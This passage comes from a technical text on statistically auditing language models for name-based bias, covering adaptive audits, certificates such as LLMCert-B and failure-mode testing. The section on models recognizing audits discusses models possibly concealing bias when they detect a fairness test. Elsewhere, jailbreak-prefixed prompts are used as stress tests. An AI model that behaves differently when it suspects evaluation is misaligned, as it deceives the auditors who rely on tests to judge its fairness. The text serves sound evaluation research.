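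The inflation in the hiring audit is probably much smaller. The original sample could not have passed the equivalence test, so Vohra and Ravikiran had no early chance to declare success. If they would have added either 600 groups or none, the probability of extending the audit and then passing the pooled test can't exceed the probability of passing after an automatic extension, which is at most 5%. This argument fails if a different first estimate would have led them to add a different number of groups, or if they would have kept adding groups after a failure. Without a written plan, nobody can check whether they would have done either.

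The new data also pass the test on their own. The estimate from the 600 new groups is +0.005 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.045 to +0.055 and $p \approx 0.02$. Testing the new data alone is the same approach as searching first and then testing on fresh calls, so the p-value is valid regardless of why the auditors collected the data.

The choice of statistical model is a more serious weakness. Vohra and Ravikiran first analysed the new groups with a model that gave an interval five times as wide as the original sample's, despite four times as much data. They explain that the model could not separate variation between names from the effect of race, and they replaced it with a simpler one for all three analyses. The explanation is plausible, but the new data would have failed the equivalence test under the first model. An auditor who plans an extension should also specify the analysis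 in advance and test it on simulated data first.

### Planning an extension with exact error control

An auditor who wants the option of extending the audit can compute a separate p-value for each stage and combine the two by a rule fixed in advance. The second p-value must be valid whatever the first was, as *Adaptive Weight Selection for Time‐To‐Event Data Under Non‐Proportional Hazards* states formally. New coin tosses in the second stage ensure this for a test of no effect. The auditor can then use the first stage's results to choose the size of the second stage, and even its templates.

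One rule, which *Adaptive designs based on the truncated product method* attributes to Bauer and Köhne, multiplies the p-values. If both are uniform and independent under the null hypothesis, their product is at most 0.0087 only 5% of the time. In the hiring audit, the p-values against an effect of +0.067 or more are about 0.22 for the original sample and 0.020 for the extension. Their product is 0.0043, which is small enough to reject. (The other direction gives an even smaller product.)

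A second rule, which *Adaptive enrichment trials* describes, converts the p-values to normal scores and adds them with weights whose squares sum to 1:

$$Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2.$$

Here the scores are 0.79 and 2.06. Weights of $\sqrt{0.2}$ and $\sqrt{0.8}$, set by the planned sample sizes, give $Z \approx 2.19$ and $p \approx 0.014$, almost the same as in the pooled analysis. The auditor must choose the weights before the second stage, or she could put nearly all the weight on whichever stage gave the result she wanted. Since Vohra and Ravikiran did not plan either rule, these calculations show only that their conclusion would have held if they had planned one.

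If she wants to keep adding data indefinitely, she can use an e-process, the running measure of evidence behind the betting tests. Koobs and Koning derive versions for equivalence tests. A simple one compares how well a gap of zero and a gap of $\Delta$ predict the estimate $\hat\mu$, given its standard error $s$:

$$e = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta(\Delta - 2\hat\mu)}{2s^2}\right).$$

The auditor computes this for each direction, multiplies the values from independent samples and uses the smaller product. The original hiring sample gives 1.27 and the extension gives 8.2, so the product is about 10, below the 20 she needs at the 5% level. She could continue sampling, and if the true gap were zero, she could expect to reach 20 after roughly 160 more groups. This method relies on the estimates being approximately normal, but the betting tests described earlier give an exact test of no effect.

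### The same applications for both groups

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether two new wordings of the instructions changed the results. Under one, Black names got 0.42 points less than White names, a gap of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.42). Under the other, the raw gap was 0.43 points. A scheduling error caused both gaps.

The schedule for the reworded prompts moved through applications and names in step, so each application appeared with only some of the names. The applications that got Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original instructions, where every application appeared with every name, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones that got White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the two new wordings changed the gap by only −0.01 and −0.02 standard deviations. A new run in which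 each application appeared equally often with each group gave changes of +0.01 and −0.01.

The raw comparison did not hold the template fixed, as a conditional randomization test would, so it repeated the error in the earlier example of nursing and engineering letters. Shuffling names among all the applications would have produced a tiny p-value, while shuffling them only within each application would have avoided the error.

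A candidate's position in the list mattered more than the wording. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest racial or gender effect in the disguised rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, but an auditor who always listed one group first could mistake the advantage of being listed first for bias.

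### When models recognize the audit

In the transparent rankings, the models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. They may treat the groups equally, or they may have detected a bias test and suppressed a preference. In that case, a valid p-value describes their behaviour under audit, which may differ from their behaviour in use.

To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier prompt in a new conversation and asked what the prompt was for. Given a list of options, the models identified every transparent ranking as a fairness test. When they answered in their own words, they did so 89% of the time. For disguised rankings, the rates were 70% with the list and 2% without it. The list seems to have suggested the answer, because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of similar rankings in which all the names came from one group. In *EvalDetectBench*,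 Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) likewise found that questions chosen for detecting recognition well in one model can do little better than chance on another.

Lukk's charity study has the best evidence for concealment. When models divided \$10,000 among requests that differed only in the names, most split it equally almost every time. When the requests also differed in their stories, the average gap between racial groups rose from \$36 to \$121. Models split the money equally in only about 3% of cases where the requests gave different reasons for the need, such as a layoff or drinking, so they were willing to favor one request over another. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values tilt their answers, telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias.

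But the reason for a need may be relevant to who should get the money, while a name is not, so a model can reasonably treat the two differently. Lukk acknowledges that equal treatment may be correct when only the names differ. The rise to \$121 is also hard to interpret because that figure is an average of absolute gaps. Random variation makes such an average positive even if a model ignores race, whereas the gap is always zero when a model splits the money equally.

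Vohra and Ravikiran's control weakens the case further. The models they tested also gave ties every time the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. The instructions allowed ties, and the models may have given them because the applications were otherwise identical. However, the models called these rankings fairness tests just as often, 89% of the time, so the control can't separate the effect of identical content from the effect of recognizing a test.

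The disguised rankings provide more direct evidence, because the models rarely described them as fairness tests. If the models were hiding a large preference in the transparent hiring rankings, it should have appeared in the disguised ones, but the average gap there was at most about 0.05 positions. This doesn't rule out concealment in lending or triage, where the limits are weaker, or by models that recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. Recognition need not change behaviour, though. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models acted much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

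## Certifying a model over a population of prompts

The equivalence tests in the hiring audit bound the average gap between groups. But that average can be near zero even if a model treats many individual candidates differently because of their names, so an auditor may prefer a bound on how often that happens. One framework gives such a bound by drawing prompts at random from a declared distribution. Another lets the auditor search that distribution for the part where the model does worst.

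### Fifty random draws

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, present a system called LLMCert-B. The auditor supplies a distribution $\Delta$ over sets of counterfactual prompts, and a bias detector $D$, which reads a model's answers to one set and returns 0 if it finds no bias. The certificate gives a range for

$$P_{(P_1,\dots,P_s)\sim\Delta}\big[D(L(P_1),\dots,L(P_s)) = 0\big],$$

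the probability that the model $L$ gives unbiased answers to a randomly drawn set. The definition excludes prompts for which the attribute matters to a good answer, such as a question about preparing to become a parent.

In the experiments, each distribution starts from one pair of prompts, for example a request to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. A program then puts the same random text in front of both prompts, either a string of 100 random tokens or a variation on known *jailbreaks*, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. For each pair and each kind of text, LLMCert-B makes 50 independent draws, runs the prompts at temperature 1 and counts the unbiased results. It then uses this count to compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every probability that an exact binomial test would not reject.

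The table shows results for 250 pairs about gender. The ranges are averages over the 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Certified range, random tokens | Certified range, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The table shows how much a certificate depends on the declared distribution, though these models are all old now. Mistral 7B looked perfect on the plain prompts but gave biased answers to most of the prompts with mixed jailbreaks. GPT-4 gave 99.9% unbiased answers even with the main jailbreak in its original form, and did worse only when the program varied that jailbreak. None of these distributions represents ordinary users, whose prompts would need a separate certificate. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain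 and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which an auditor can declare a distribution and draw independent prompts from it.

### What a clean record leaves open

The best possible record is 50 unbiased results out of 50. If the true rate of biased results is $\pi$, the probability of such a record is $(1-\pi)^{50}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

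$$(1-\pi)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad \pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. If an auditor sees no changed answers in 50 pairs, the formula allows a bias rate of up to 5.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo happened to change its answer on 5.8% of the pairs in the large hiring audit, so an auditor who drew 50 of those pairs at random would see no changed answers about one time in twenty.

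LLMCert-B reports a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error at each end. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also describes this version. Its limit after 50 clean draws is 7.1%, which is why the best certificates in the table start at 93%. A one-sided limit of 1% takes 299 clean draws, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. One biased result in 50 raises the one-sided limit from 5.8% to 9.1%.

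The limit applies to results the detector flags, and the detector makes mistakes. Chaudhary and colleagues compared their gender detector with human judgements of 490 pairs of answers. When it flagged a pair, people agreed 93% of the time, but it found only half of the pairs people considered biased. If it misses half of the biased results, a limit of 5.8% on flagged results allows a true rate of up to 11.6%. People's judgements also vary, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns that a certificate based on an imperfect judge inherits any bias in the human labels used to calibrate the judge.

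The detector for race has the opposite problem: it can flag noise as bias. It flags a set of answers if the model agrees with a stereotype about one group but not about another. As with the six names in AgentFairBench, comparing more groups makes a chance difference more likely. If race has no effect, three answers differ 1.5 times as often as two. When Chaudhary and colleagues went from two racial groups to three, the certified range for Mistral 7B with one kind of altered jailbreak fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. Judging by the midpoints, the share of flagged sets rose from about 40% to 67%. Most of that rise would occur even if race had no effect on the answers.

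Each draw in LLMCert-B combines a random prompt with random answers. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the risk for each prompt, so only the choice of prompts remains random. It then applies the same Clopper–Pearson interval to the share of risky prompts.

### Why the draws must not depend on earlier answers

The formula $(1-\pi)^{50}$ assumes that every draw has the same probability of being biased, regardless of earlier results. Suppose a model gives biased answers for half of all nursing résumés and for no others, and nursing résumés are a fifth of the population. The true rate is then 10%. An auditor draws the first résumé at random and stays with that occupation for as long as she sees no bias. Four times out of five she starts with another occupation, gets 50 clean results and reports an upper limit of 5.8%. Her limit is too low in at least 80% of audits, when it should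 be too low in at most 5%. With independent draws, only about one audit in 200 would find no bias in this model.

An auditor who searches for bias is likely to make the opposite error and overstate how common it is. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough can also invalidate it. *CELEUS* (2026) tested an existing method that regroups the test questions based on earlier results and stops at a chosen precision. In simulations, that method's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

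*CELEUS* proposes a repair for an auditor whose program picks questions with known probabilities, none of them too close to zero. A small model first guesses the result for every question in a pool of $N$. After each real result, the method adds up the results so far and the guesses for the remaining questions, and then corrects for the error in the latest guess:

$$\hat S_t = \frac{\text{earlier results} + \text{remaining guesses}}{N} + \frac{\text{result} - \text{guess}}{N q_t}.$$

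Here $q_t$ is the probability that the program picked this question. Dividing by it gives less weight to questions the program favours, so the estimate is right on average. An e-process turns these estimates into an interval that is valid whenever the auditor stops. Its miss rate in the same simulations was 2.1%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method typically needed 3,242 of 115,700 questions for an interval 5 percentage points wide, compared with 8,144 for an e-process with uniform sampling. Like the weighted randomization tests, the method can't handle an auditor who picks questions on a hunch.

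### The model's null hypothesis and the auditor's

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor follow hunches by testing only whether some sizeable subgroup of cases fails, instead of testing the overall rate. Let $V(S)$ be the model's average score on subgroup $S$, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A *failure mode* is a subgroup that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the population and has $V(S)$ below a threshold $q$. At each step $t$, the auditor picks a subgroup $S_t$ for any reason she likes, and a program draws a case from it at random.

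The *model's null hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists, so $V(S) \ge q$ for every subgroup of at least the minimum size. The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that her strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of $m$ cases and keep choosing failing subgroups afterwards, so $V(S_t) < q$ for every $t \ge m$. Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's shows that the model has passed this audit.

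The tests use the same betting argument as before. To test the model's null hypothesis, the auditor bets that accuracy is only $q-\delta$. Each answer multiplies her wealth by

$$\frac{q-\delta}{q} \text{ if it is correct,} \qquad \frac{1-q+\delta}{1-q} \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

With $q = 0.85$ and $\delta = 0.25$, the factors are 0.71 and 2.67. Their average is 1 if the subgroup's accuracy is exactly 85%, and less than 1 if the accuracy is higher, so she can't expect to gain from a model without failure modes. If she has found a subgroup with 60% accuracy, her wealth reaches 20 after about 19 cases on average.

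The test of the auditor's null hypothesis bets in the opposite direction, that accuracy is higher than $q$, and starts only at case $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find a failure within her budget. With a bet on 95% accuracy, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.12 and a wrong one by 0.33, so the model needs at least 27 correct answers to pass.

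Zhou and colleagues also describe more flexible bets. One estimates the failure rate from earlier cases instead of fixing $\delta$. Another spreads the stake over many possible starting times, because an auditor may take a while to find a failing subgroup and would otherwise lose money while searching.

The two null hypotheses can't both be true, since a strategy can end up on failing subgroups only if some exist. Running both tests at the 5% level therefore keeps the total probability of a false rejection at 5%. But both can be false, in which case the model passes the audit even though it fails a sizeable group that this auditor would never find.

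### When passing the audit means that the model is sound

To exclude that case, Zhou and colleagues require the strategy to be *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the average score of the subgroups the strategy picks eventually falls below $q$. They prove that, for such a strategy, the two null hypotheses become opposites as the budget $m$ grows to infinity. If the auditor's null is true, the subgroup she ends up on is a failure mode, so the model's null is false. Conversely, if the model's null is false, a consistent strategy will settle on failing subgroups, so the auditor's null is true.

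The theorem gives no bound on how large $m$ has to be. A consistent strategy could need a million cases, so an auditor with 200 cases can't use the theorem to certify a model.

The definition of a subgroup makes this harder, because in principle any large enough collection of cases counts. Suppose a deterministic model is wrong on 1% of questions, and a subgroup must contain at least 5% of the population. A subgroup that consists of all the errors and four times as many correct answers is 80% accurate. If the threshold is 85%, the model has a failure mode even though it is right 99% of the time. If the errors follow no pattern, an auditor could find this subgroup only by finding the errors one at a time. She can avoid the problem by declaring in advance which features may define a subgroup, such as occupation and years of experience.

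### Findings from about 20 cases

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on 448 science questions with simulated answers. They used a threshold of 85%, a 5% error level and at most 250 cases. In one version, the model answered only 25 to 40% of chemistry questions correctly. They ran each setting 100 times, with $m = 40$.

An auditor that knew where the failure was could detect it within 15 to 25 cases, and auditors that had to find it needed more. Any verdict before case 40 is a finding of failure, because a model can't pass that early. When the model had no failure mode, no method reported one. By the same arithmetic as for 50 clean draws, with zero false alarms in 100 runs, any one method's false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.0%, so the 5% guarantee depends more on the proof than on this experiment.

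Auditors that sampled evenly across the known subgroups often passed models that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues note that these results are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but that readers may take them as evidence that the models are sound. Adaptive auditors needed many more cases to pass a sound model, because they kept finding its weakest areas.

The simulated auditor usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing at random from a subgroup, as the theory requires. This probably did little harm, because the simulated accuracy depended only on a question's subject and level. With real questions, picking the hardest ones from a subgroup could produce a false finding of failure.

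The second experiment audited a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from 81 clinical notes. The model's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to sample more from categories where accuracy was low. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

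### From accuracy to bias

Zhou and colleagues test whether answers are correct. The translation to bias that follows is not in their paper.

The simplest translation scores a counterfactual pair 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. $V(S)$ is then the rate of agreement in a subgroup, and the threshold has to allow for the noise floor, the rate at which identical runs disagree. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study of a clinical agent, that rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for controlled substances. With a threshold of 90% agreement, an unbiased model with this much noise would fail on controlled substances, but a model would pass on intensive care even if changing the name raised disagreement from 2% to 9%.

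The auditor could instead run each name twice and test how much more often answers differ between names than within a name. If she wants to fail only models that react more to a name than to a harmless rewording, she could replace the repeats with matched paraphrases like those of Yang and colleagues. But for yes-or-no answers, the excess over within-name disagreement is the square of the difference in approval rates. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would therefore pass a model whose approval rates for Emily and Lakisha differ by 22 points on every résumé.

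A signed score is better. Let $D$ be $+1$ if only Emily gets a yes, $-1$ if only Lakisha does, and 0 otherwise. To test whether any sizeable subgroup favours one name by more than a tolerance $\tau$, the auditor can bet on $D$ with the pair of games that Chugg and colleagues use for group gaps. Noise in $D$ cancels on average, so the auditor doesn't have to raise $\tau$ to allow for it.

A program still has to draw the résumés at random within each subgroup. In the earlier betting test, the auditor could handpick every résumé because the null hypothesis was that the name had no effect on any of them. A tolerance applies only to a subgroup's average, so nursing résumés may meet a limit of 5 points even though the gap is 20 points on some of them. An auditor who handpicked those would reject a true null hypothesis. If she writes the résumés herself or has a language model write them, Zhou and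 colleagues advise describing the result as applying to the cases this process generates, which may differ from those the system processes in use.

### No sample can prove exact independence

An auditor can't prove by sampling that a name has no effect, though she can refute it. Suppose a procedure for declaring models free of any effect wrongly clears each model that has one at most 5% of the time. Consider an unbiased model and a copy that differs only in turning a yes for Lakisha into a no with probability $d$. In an audit of $n$ pairs, the two can give the same answers throughout with probability at least $1 - nd$, so the procedure clears the unbiased model with probability at most $0.05 + nd$. Since $d$ can be as small as we like, the procedure clears even an unbiased model at most 5% of the time.

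A positive certificate therefore needs a tolerance, such as a bias rate of 5.8% or a gap of 5 points. It also needs a declared population, since the ranges for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B changed completely when the text before the prompt changed. The certificate covers only the version and settings the auditor tested. In Facchini's audit, one gap in GPT-4.1's answers disappeared within a year. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that even a change during the evaluation can undermine a decision to stop.

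Renewing a certificate after each update is quick, since LLMCert-B takes a minute or two per certificate for models that respond reasonably fast. But if a company renews a 95% certificate 20 times, about one of the limits may be wrong. The company could keep the probability of any wrong limit at or below 5% by allowing each certificate a 0.25% chance of error. Each certificate would then need 100 clean draws instead of 50 to certify the same limit of 5.8%.
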